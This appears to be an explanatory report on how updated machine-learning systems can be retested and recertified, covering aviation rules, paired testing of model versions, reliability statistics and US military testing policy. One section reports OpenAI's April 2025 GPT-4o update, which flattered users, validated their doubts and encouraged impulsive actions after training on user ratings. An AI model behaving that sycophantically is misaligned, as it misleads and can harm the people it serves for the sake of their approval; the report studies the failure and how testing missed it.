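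A system that keeps learning may change between flights, so nobody can approve each version. The FAA suggests that regulators might need new rules for such systems, perhaps requiring active monitoring or "recurrent certification". This resembles continuous vetting, but the FAA considers it a low priority and expected in 2024 that it would stay in early research for more than three years. For now, EASA's 2024 paper rules out systems that learn in service.

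When a fixed system's surroundings move outside the conditions the developer considered, the FAA would use its existing programme for monitoring aircraft in service. The roadmap does not set a level of drift at which a manufacturer must retrain or retest. It also does not explain what to do if conditions stay within the approved range but the correct answers change, as when a new virus changed what a hazy X-ray meant.

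The FAA has started with systems whose failure would do little harm. Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, developed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes, to replace an algorithm that needed much more computing power. Pilots can ignore its advice, so the network is a Level D function. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show that the network met the regulations.

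A network like this should be unusually easy to retest after retraining, because engineers can use the original algorithm to calculate the right answer for as many cases as they like. EASA's paper similarly allows some models that imitate a detailed simulation to be tested entirely on data from that simulation, but developers then have to establish how accurate the simulation is. A camera system has no algorithm that supplies the right answers, so people have to label new images.

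### Rules and standards still in draft

In November 2025 EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, as AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported. EASA says the proposal sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It provides a general framework, which a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply to the regulations for each area of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In the meantime, EASA can apply its concept paper to individual projects through special conditions.

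EASA has also drafted a third issue of the concept paper. It adds other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It also adds more automated operations that don't require a person to be present. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August.

Manufacturers hope to follow a single standard in America and Europe. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE, has worked on AI in aviation since 2019. Its draft standard is called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The committee's presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes a first edition limited to models that learn from labelled examples, stay fixed in service and belong to Level C or below. An early ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee planned to publish in June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard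 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027.

The presentation does not mention retraining. It treats a deployed model as ordinary software, "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". This suits the altitude chime, which will be as correct in ten years as it is today, but it suits a model less well. Sridhar and colleagues found drift in their airborne vehicle detector, which encountered vehicles and conditions missing from its training data.

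### Objections from manufacturers, regulators and researchers

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, argue that manufacturers might have to certify the same system twice if American and European regulators demand different evidence. They expect that the cost would probably keep machine learning off aircraft. Their employers would benefit from a single process, but the concern is reasonable, especially for models that need frequent updates, because manufacturers would pay the extra cost for each update. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that regulators accept each other's findings under an existing agreement between the United States and the EU, which could reduce that cost.

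A shared standard would leave some disagreements unresolved. The FAA is concerned that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on how the finished model behaves. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants evidence about, for example, the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how completely the data cover its operating conditions.

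This difference affects how much work a manufacturer must repeat after retraining a model. If regulators relied mainly on evidence about the finished model, the manufacturer could retest each new version without documenting the whole development process again. But tests can miss problems. If the same people mislabelled both the training images and the test images, for example, the model could score well by repeating their mistakes. Regulators therefore need evidence about both the finished model and its development, although after a small retraining it would make sense to review only the data and training steps that changed.

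Sridhar and colleagues object that certifying models entirely by hand is impractical because the models are so complex and use so much data. They propose combining automated tests of the data and the model with human review to produce a certification score out of 100. Automation would make the tests cheaper to repeat after each update. However, the score is a weighted average, so good results in one area can hide a serious weakness in another. If three equally weighted processes scored 95 and the fourth, which manages updates, scored 40, the overall score would be 81, or "strong assurance" on their scale.

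This weakness matters because their own test system lacked a structured process for updates after certification, which lowered its score in that area. A minimum score for each process would prevent high scores elsewhere from offsetting that low one.

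## How can an updated model be shown to be no worse?

An operator can show that an updated model is no worse than the previous version, within a stated tolerance, by running both on the same cases and checking which is right where they disagree. Average accuracy can rise even when the updated model gets some cases wrong that the previous version got right.

### New errors behind a better average

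Suppose engineers retrain the X-ray model and test both versions on the same 1,000 labelled images. Accuracy rises from 90% to 91%.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

The update corrected 40 errors and introduced 30 new ones. Researchers call these new errors negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong. Here the rate is 30/900, or 3.3%.

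A third of the new version's errors are therefore new to staff. Radiologists who have used the old version for a year may know that it is less accurate on images from portable machines and check those themselves, but they have no reason to check the 30 images that it used to get right. Other software may also depend on the old answers. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that negative flips can disrupt later steps in a workflow even when average performance improves. Negative flips are most likely when developers add new categories, such as tuberculosis in the X-ray model.

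### Testing in pairs

The rise from 90% to 91% could be chance. The two versions are both right or both wrong on 930 images, so those images can't show which version is better. On each of the other 70, only one version is right, and if the versions were equally accurate, it would be equally likely to be either one. The new version would then be right on 40 or more of the 70 about 14% of the time, so this test is weak evidence of an improvement. Quinn McNemar published this way of comparing paired results in 1947.

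But the hospital may only need to know that the new version is not much worse. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is

√[40 + 30 − (40 − 30)² / 1,000] / 1,000 ≈ 0.84 percentage points

With 95% confidence, the new version is at most about 0.4 points less accurate than the old one (1.645 × 0.84 − 1 ≈ 0.4). The update would pass if the hospital had decided before the test to tolerate a fall of half a point. If the hospital had tested each version on a separate set of 1,000 images, the standard error would have been 1.3 points, and it could have ruled out only a fall of more than about 1.2 points.

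Pairing also reduces labelling. The hospital can run both versions on unlabelled images, and radiologists then have to label only the 70 on which the versions disagree. However, this measures only the difference between the versions, so it would not reveal the 60 images that both get wrong.

### Certifying an update with few labels

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure for approving updates, called DISCERN. The operator chooses a tolerance, such as a fall of 1 point, and runs both versions on incoming cases. If the operator can be confident that the versions disagree on fewer than 1% of cases, the update passes without any labels, as in the earlier check for many small changes. Otherwise, people label a random sample of the disagreements. The update passes once the largest plausible fall is below the tolerance, and fails once the smallest plausible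 fall is above zero. Unlike with an ordinary significance test, the operator can check the results as often as they like without raising the overall risk of a wrong verdict above the chosen limit.

If the versions disagree on a share ρ of cases and the tolerance is ε, the number of labels needed grows roughly as ρ²/ε² when only the disagreements are labeled. Labeling cases without knowing where the versions disagree takes roughly ρ/ε² labels, which is 1/ρ times as many, or about 14 times as many at 7% disagreement.

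Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of models, most of them small classifiers. With a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of audits of acceptable updates needed no labels. When the versions disagreed on more than 1% of cases, the median audit needed 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling every case in turn. In the main tests, DISCERN caught 651 of 660 accuracy drops of 2 points or more within 5,000 cases, and it never rejected an update that was at least as accurate as the old version. One form of compression that an engineer might have assumed was safe typically cut accuracy by 14 points, whereas two other forms had almost no effect.

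The basic guarantee requires that two versions perform equally well whenever they give the same answer. This is true of accuracy but not of calibration, since two models can both answer "pneumonia" with different probabilities. The guarantee also requires that the decision to label a case not depend on how the case turned out. If staff label cases because patients complained, for example, the sample will contain too many errors.

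The method also requires cases to keep coming from the same distribution, and Balachandran tested it on cases whose mix changed. The method calculates a range for the difference in accuracy, which should exclude the true value in at most 5% of runs. The range excluded the true value in 6.4% of runs when the mix changed smoothly and in 15.9% when it changed in bursts. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases gave failure rates of 0.01% and 6.5% per block of 2,000. Each run had 20 blocks, so runs with bursts still averaged more than one failure. An operator who knows the mix is changing quickly should wait or collect more labels before relying on the certificate.

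### Declaring in advance what may change

DISCERN takes the least work when an update changes very little, but developers usually want an update to change something. If engineers retrain the X-ray model to correct its errors on portable images, many answers on those images should change. The hospital also needs to know whether answers on other images have stayed the same.

*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) proposes checking updates against a declared change envelope, a description of the inputs on which answers may change. Before training, the developer writes this description and publishes its hash, a digital fingerprint that would expose any later edit. After training, the operator runs both versions of the model and counts the answers that changed on inputs outside the envelope, which requires no labels. If the developer didn't commit in advance, they could define the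 envelope to fit whatever changed. The FDA's change control plans also list permitted changes in advance, and an audit like this could provide evidence that an update made no others.

Usama and Qadir trained language models on narrow tasks and audited them with multiple-choice questions from eleven domains. A medical update to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, changed 22.1% of its answers to medical questions and 9.9% of its answers to all other questions. On the other questions, 7.7% of answers switched between right and wrong, but accuracy rose by 1.1 points, so the average alone would not have revealed the switches.

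To limit such changes, they added a training penalty for departing from the old version's answers on unlabelled questions in the same format. They then applied four updates in succession, covering medicine, law, a rule for sorting news stories and a set of edited facts. The table shows how far the model after the fourth update had changed from the original outside all the declared envelopes.

| Model | Plain updates | Constrained updates |
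|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 19.0% | 4.3% |
| Llama | 41.1% | 5.8% |

For comparison, rerunning an unchanged model with its questions grouped into different batches changed about 1% of answers because of small numerical differences. The constraint also weakened one of the intended changes. With the constraint, the update that edited facts raised the share of edited answers by 32 points on Qwen and 52 on Llama, compared with 45 and 60 without it.

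Usama and Qadir prove that, over a series of updates, the total change outside all the envelopes can't exceed the sum of the changes outside each update's own envelope. With a limit of 5% per update, that sum can reach 100% after 20 updates, at which point the bound guarantees nothing, so the operator still needs to compare the updated model directly with the original.

An average over all questions outside the envelope can hide severe damage to one group of them. In one experiment, a constrained update that edited facts changed only 5.3% of Qwen's answers outside the envelope overall, but about 90% of its answers to similar questions about other people and places. A hospital should therefore set separate limits for the groups of questions that matter most. It also needs labels to tell whether the changes inside the envelope are improvements.

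### How much of the old system's record counts?

These comparisons need many cases on which the versions can disagree. Software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency may have very few such cases, so its owner might instead argue that the old system was reliable and its replacement is probably better. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much confidence in the replacement this argument can justify.

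Suppose an assessor knows that the old system fails with probability *p* each time someone or something calls on it, and has confidence *c* that the new one is no worse. The highest expected failure probability consistent with those beliefs is

*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × 1

The 1 is there because, if the new system is worse, nothing the assessor has claimed limits how much worse it is. If the old system fails once in 1,000 demands, the results are:

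| Confidence that the new system is no worse | Worst-case expected failures per 1,000 demands |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 99% | 11 |
| 90% | 101 |

Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. The remaining 1% doubt raises the worst case to about 11 failures per 1,000, because it assumes that the system fails every time if the assessor is wrong. This is very pessimistic for a replacement, since few fail every time and a short test can rule that out. If the assessor is also 90% sure that the new system is no worse than the old one, the worst case for the new system is 111 failures per 1,000 demands before testing. Ten tests without a failure reduce it to about 5, and 1,000 reduce it to 1.04. No number of tests can bring it below 1, because the assessor has not claimed that either system is better than that.

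Knowing more about the old system can lower this floor, but doubt about the replacement still limits how low it can go. In another of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor has a full probability distribution for the old system's failure rate, with an average of about 1 in 1,000. A 10% doubt about the replacement then leaves a floor of about 1 in 10,000, and a 1% doubt leaves one of about 1 in 100,000. In the worst case, the replacement is worse exactly when the old system was exceptionally reliable.

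Littlewood and colleagues show that it is optimistic to start from the old system's distribution and update it with the new system's test results, even if the new system is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, after 100,000 tests without a failure, this method gives about 9 expected failures per million demands, whereas the worst case is 26. The new system might be just enough better than a poor old one to pass the tests, but still less reliable than this method implies.

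Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, point out that the industrial standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider this too strict, since small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. How much the old system's record counts should depend on why anyone expects the new one to be better. If a reactor's engineers add an independent monitor that can also shut it down, the new system should fail only where the old one would have failed too. A bug fix is weaker grounds for confidence, because fixes sometimes introduce new bugs.

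Retraining a model is closer to a bug fix, as the 30 new errors in the X-ray example illustrate. But a paired test can put an upper limit on how much worse the new version could be on ordinary cases, so the assessor does not have to allow for it failing every time. The old model's record can then count towards the new one on those cases, though not on rare cases the test did not include.

This problem also arises when software stays the same but its surroundings change. Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new flights would be no more demanding for it, and the first Ariane 5 broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996.

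### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A comparison can also miss a decline in something that nobody measured. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had tested the update on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, run safety tests that focused mostly on malicious users, and tried it on a small share of its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests generally looked good and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the other results, and later described the decision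 as "the wrong call".

The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial measured the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would probably do well in it. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

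OpenAI staff found the problem by monitoring user feedback and internal signals after the release. By Sunday 27 April they had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days were enough for the update to affect many people.

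Counting changed answers would not have helped OpenAI much. When Usama and Qadir reran unchanged models with prompts grouped into different batches, 11% to 21% of open-ended chat replies changed in substance. OpenAI could instead have asked reviewers which version's replies to the same messages were more sycophantic, but only if someone had thought to test for sycophancy. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural concerns even when user ratings look good.

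## How does the US military test AI after fielding?

The US military's rules require programmes to monitor AI systems after fielding them, and to retest them when the systems or their surroundings change. There is much less public evidence that programmes do this. The most detailed rules exclude generative AI, although the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) now wants to field new commercial models within 30 days of their release.

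### One large test or many small ones

Under the older sequence, a programme tests a new system in two stages before fielding it. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the system meets its specifications. In operational testing, troops like those who will use the system try it in realistic conditions. A senior official then decides whether to field it. For major weapons, federal law requires operational testing before full production. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee that testing independently of the people who develop and buy the weapons.

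This approach suits a howitzer, which changes little from year to year. But if an operational test takes six months and developers release new software every two months, the testers' report describes a version three releases old. The Defense Innovation Board (2018), a panel of outside advisers, said the Defense Department should stop treating software development and sustainment as entirely separate phases.

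In 2020 the department created a separate route for software, the software acquisition pathway. According to Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*, a guide for programme staff, programmes on this pathway must release new capabilities at least once a year after the first release, and fix security weaknesses sooner if necessary. They run automated security tests and monitor the software in use. The programme decides what goes into each release, and users judge at least once a year whether the software has been worth the money.

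### Continuous authorization to operate

Before software can run on a military network, an official has to accept its security risks and grant an authorization to operate. Repeating this for every release would take too long, so the Department of Defense can grant a continuous authorization instead. Under the department's *cATO Evaluation Criteria*, an organisation with a continuous authorization may assess and deploy new parts of a system itself, as long as they stay within agreed limits on risk. The authorization depends on continual assessment of the organisation's processes, its teams' skills and the platform it builds software on. Staff of the department's chief information officer review requests for continuous authorization.

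Officials therefore approve the developer and its methods instead of each release, which makes continuous authorization look more like a person's security clearance than a certificate for a model. Continuous authorization also covers only security. A model that stopped recognising tanks in snow could pass every security scan, and its developer could keep deploying updates to it. The same automated system could run accuracy tests before each release, but a programme would have to add them.

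### The 2024 test manual

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the US Department of Defense's most detailed rules on operational testing of AI. Each programme manager must plan for the period after deployment and set criteria for triggering new operational tests. The test strategy must list the measures that testers will re-evaluate as sensors, data and threats change, and include a plan for monitoring changes in the system's design or environment. Test organisations must enable timely detection of data drift and support tools that raise alerts, disengage the system or return it to an earlier version.

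The manual doesn't specify how much drift should trigger a test. That makes sense for rules that cover everything from maintenance software to weapons, but it lets a programme manager who is behind schedule choose a lenient threshold. The operational test office can object if the programme is on its oversight list, because it approves those programmes' test plans.

Testers must also keep an independent set of test data that they never share with the developers. It has to represent real operations, include unfamiliar examples and grow over time. Such a set could make retesting much faster. If testers already hold 5,000 labelled images, for example, they can run an updated model on them overnight without first having to collect and label images.

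The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which models learn from labelled examples, and does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning. The Department of Defense plans to extend it once test methods for those techniques mature. Separate guides, including the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), cover testing during development.

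A newer instruction, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on 8 September 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction makes the department's components responsible for checking that each AI capability's performance benchmarks are sufficient before deployment, and for monitoring them continuously in operation. These benchmarks protect users only if someone has decided in advance what to do when performance falls below them. Software teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. These records would help testers work out which software to recheck if a model turned out to be faulty.

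### Changed weapons under Directive 3000.09

Weapons that choose their own targets face an additional review. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

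A modified weapon needs both approvals again if it differs so substantially from the approved version that it falls outside what the officials reviewed. The difference can be in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the countermeasures it is likely to face. Suppose officials have approved a munition that circles over a desert and attacks tanks. The directive would probably apply as follows:

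| Change | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| Engineers retrain it on more desert images of the same tanks | Tests of the new version, but probably no new senior review |
| Engineers adapt it to find tanks in snowy forests | Tests and a new senior review, if the approval covered only deserts |
| Engineers add supply trucks to its targets | Tests and a new senior review |
| The enemy starts using inflatable decoys, and the munition stays the same | Monitoring should lead to more tests |

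The comparison is with what the officials approved, so a series of small updates can't escape review just because each one differs little from the last. But the directive does not define "substantially". The military service that owns the weapon submits it for review, and a working group gives advice on whether a review is necessary, but only when asked. The service that wants to field the update therefore makes the first judgement about whether it needs approval.

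Many weapons are exempt from the senior review. They include semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets are chosen by an operator, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting down incoming missiles or drones. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

The testing rules apply even to exempt weapons. After the first operational test, testers must check that later changes have not broken critical safety features, as the director of operational testing requires. The directive also requires separate tests for each new or revised operating state, such as searching, tracking, waiting for an operator or firing. If an update changes which states can follow which, for instance by letting a weapon fire without waiting for the operator, the director may require a new operational test of the whole system.

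Retraining can make a weapon more dangerous without changing any of these states. The munition might still move from searching to tracking whenever it recognises a tank, but now mistake some buses for tanks. Testers would have to cover this under the general rule on safety features, by treating the ability to tell tanks from buses as a safety feature.

The service that owns the weapon must also monitor it for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. Before fielding, the senior officials verify that this monitoring is in place and covers the weapon's environment, data inputs and use. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to fix faults found later.

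These rules may have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update of the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update, so the description above follows the 2023 version.

### Maven and the public record

It is hard to find out how programmes apply these policies. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed little about how it has used Directive 3000.09 or which weapons it has reviewed. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often a modified weapon has gone back for a second senior review.

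Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help troops find potential targets in images and other data, is the best-known system that could provide evidence. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy could fall to 30% or less in snow. A model could therefore lose half its accuracy when a unit moves north for the winter, even if nobody changes the software. These figures are old, and developers have probably replaced the models since. It is unclear from the figures whether testers checked each later version in snow before units received it.

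CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Defining Autonomy* that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a formal programme of record in March 2026, which should give it a more settled place in the department's budget and acquisition system. But Maven would not need the senior review for autonomous weapons as long as people select the targets. CSIS argues that the directive should explicitly cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, since such software may soon do this without a human operator.

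The department could publish more without revealing how well a weapon works. For example, it could report how many fielded AI systems it retested in a year, what prompted the tests and how many updates failed. The government already publishes quarterly figures of this kind on personnel vetting.

### The cut in the operational test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink from 94 civilian and military staff to 46, and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called them reckless and warned that an office that small might not be able to oversee critical programmes properly.

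The military services' own test agencies run most operational tests, and the central office mainly approves their plans and judges their results, so the argument about duplication has some force. But the services also want their weapons fielded, so another test by a service cannot fully replace an outside review.

The cuts also affect testing after fielding. Directive 3000.09 makes the director responsible for standards on collecting data from fielded weapons and for deciding what further tests a changed weapon needs. If a model receives six updates a year instead of one, the office has six times as many changes to consider, now with half as many staff. Automation can speed up the tests, but someone still has to decide whether they were the right ones. The staff numbers alone don't show that the office has missed faults. Better evidence would be how many test plans it still reviews and how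 many serious problems troops find in systems that passed.

### New models within 30 days

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026). According to a law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), it directs the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. The office must also report monthly on how quickly its leading projects deploy AI. The memorandum makes the 30-day target a "primary procurement criterion" for future models, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

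According to Holland & Knight's summary, the target requires arrangements that make it possible to deploy every new model within 30 days. Some coverage describes it as an order to deploy every new model in that time. Under the summary's weaker wording, a programme could presumably still hold back a model that failed its tests, although the monthly reports on speed would give it a reason to deploy the model anyway.

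Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued for the policy by saying that "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to ExecutiveGov. CSIS makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons, pointing out that Russia already uses them in Ukraine and learns from each engagement. Delay can also lead to avoidable errors in more routine work. If analysts use a model on 1,000 reports a day and a new version would cut its error rate from 5% to 3%, waiting 30 days to deploy it would result in about 600 more errors.

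Whether 30 days is long enough for a proper test depends on preparation. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 93% takes about 820 labelled cases. Testers who already have them could finish in a day or two, but labelling them at 30 a day would take almost the whole month. The department's most ambitious deadline applies to generative models, for which its operational testing rules are least developed. These models are harder to test because their answers are often long and open-ended, and the 2024 manual contains no procedure for them.

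The January strategy also lists testing and certification among the obstacles to rapid fielding, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. The law requires operational testing of major weapons, so the board can't waive it. The AI test manual is mostly department policy, so the board could waive most of its requirements.

NSPM-11 partly addresses the lack of methods. It gave the department and the intelligence agencies until 3 October 2026 to submit standard methods for testing AI, including ways to sustain high-security systems. White House officials review the methods first, and some may stay classified.

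Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, questioned in a letter whether 90 days was long enough to analyse how changes to Directive 3000.09 would affect American troops. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly-fire incidents, and warned that adversaries might deliberately manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause them. An adversary that studies a weapon can look for inputs that the tests left out, so a good average test score is less reassuring for a weapon than for a system used in a hospital.

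So far, the fastest updates seem to affect analysis and planning software more than weapons. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that the department is not publicly known to use any frontier model in an autonomous weapon.

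### Who controls a supplier's updates?

A military unit that uses a commercial model has the same problem as the hospital, because the supplier can replace the model and keep the name. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was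 a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A California court had ruled in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

Requiring government approval would stop a supplier from changing a model secretly, but the approving official would still need test results to know whether the new version works. The requirement can also delay an urgent repair. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o after its sycophantic update, and a supplier that had to wait for approval might take longer. The government could avoid this delay by pre-approving a return to the last version that passed its tests, provided the supplier keeps that version available and the unit's other software still works with it.

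## How can a warning system be recertified when the event it warns of never occurs?

An authority can use a warning system's everyday record to judge how often it raises false alarms. But evidence that the system would detect the event itself has to come from substitutes for the event, all of which differ from it in important ways. Nuclear missile attack is the clearest case. In Falcone's example, a classifier removes false missile tracks from warning data. When it leaves a false track in, operators soon find out because no missile arrives. But they can't tell from its record whether it would also remove the tracks of a real attack.

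American figures show how one-sided the evidence is. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted the conferences that duty officers held to evaluate warnings at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and three other command posts. In the 18 months to June 1980, the officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, enough to estimate a rate of about eight a month. A classifier that labelled every warning harmless would have been right all 147 times, and the officers had never held a missile attack conference, the final stage, which brings in the president.

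### The rule of three

Suppose the classifier detects every attack in *n* independent, realistic tests. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of such a perfect result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a classifier's miss rate is below 1 in 100 takes about 300 tests without a miss, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A single miss in 30,000 tests would raise the upper limit on the miss rate to about 1.6 in 10,000. If engineers then repaired the classifier, they would need to start counting again because it would be a new version.

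The tests also have to be independent. Suppose engineers produce 30,000 simulated attacks by making 1,000 small variations on each of 30 scenarios. If the classifier detects either all or none of the variations on each scenario, they have effectively run only 30 tests, and the upper limit is about 10%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

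### What testing alone can show

Some systems need more testing than anyone has time to do. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that must have no more than one chance in a billion of failing on a 10-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Seeing a single failure would take an average of 1.1 million years with one copy under test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

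A long record without failure also supports less confidence than people might expect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that, for an assessor who starts with no other evidence, a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has probability

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

of running for another *t* hours. After 1,000 perfect hours, there is only an even chance of another 1,000. A developer's reputation adds little. If a method has produced *n* successful systems out of *n*, the same approach gives a probability of (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2) that the next will succeed, which is 92% after ten successes. Combining such evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini conclude that it falls far short of the most demanding requirements.

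Testing time is less of an obstacle for the missile classifier. Butler and Finelli accept that engineers could verify a very low failure rate by testing if the system is rarely called upon and each test is quick. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so simulating 30,000 attacks at normal speed would take 15,000 hours, or about a week on 100 computers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers have made much longer tests feasible, but that doubts remain about whether the test equipment and the judgement of right answers can be trusted. The right answer is known in a simulated attack, so the main doubt is whether a real attack would look the same.

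### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor usually knows something about the system before testing starts. Ordinary Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with test results, but it requires a probability for every possible miss rate, and few experts could justify such detailed beliefs. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and assumes the worst about everything else. The earlier worst-case figures for replacing a reactor's shutdown software came from this method.

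Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from one belief, such as 90% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Call the confidence *c* and the claimed limit *y*. After *n* tests without a miss, the worst-case probability of missing the next attack is the largest value, over all *p* above *y*, of

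[*c* *y* (1 − *y*)ⁿ + (1 − *c*) *p* (1 − *p*)ⁿ] / [*c* (1 − *y*)ⁿ + (1 − *c*) (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Here *p* is the miss rate if the claim is wrong. Without any tests, the worst case is *p* = 1, as in the reactor example. With 90% initial confidence and 1,000 successful tests, the worst case is a miss rate of about 1 in 900. That rate is poor, but a system with it would still have a 32% chance of passing every test.

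The table gives the worst-case number of misses per 10,000 attacks, for a claimed limit of 1 in 10,000.

| Confidence before testing | No tests | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 1,001 | 1.4 | 1.04 |
| 99% | 101 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

Even an assessor who starts with 50% confidence can get close to the claimed limit with 10,000 tests, whereas the rule of three would need 30,000. But the table's figures are averages over what the assessor believes, so the low ones are justified only if the initial 50% was. The rule of three gives a limit on the miss rate without using any prior belief.

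Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, list evidence that could justify such a belief: successful use in other environments, detailed analysis of parts of the code, and the quality of the development process and team. Little of this evidence exists for a missile classifier. No country has used one during a nuclear attack, and if it is a neural network, engineers can't trace its weights to requirements. Salako and Muhammad also caution that assumptions that are conservative for one claim may not be for another.

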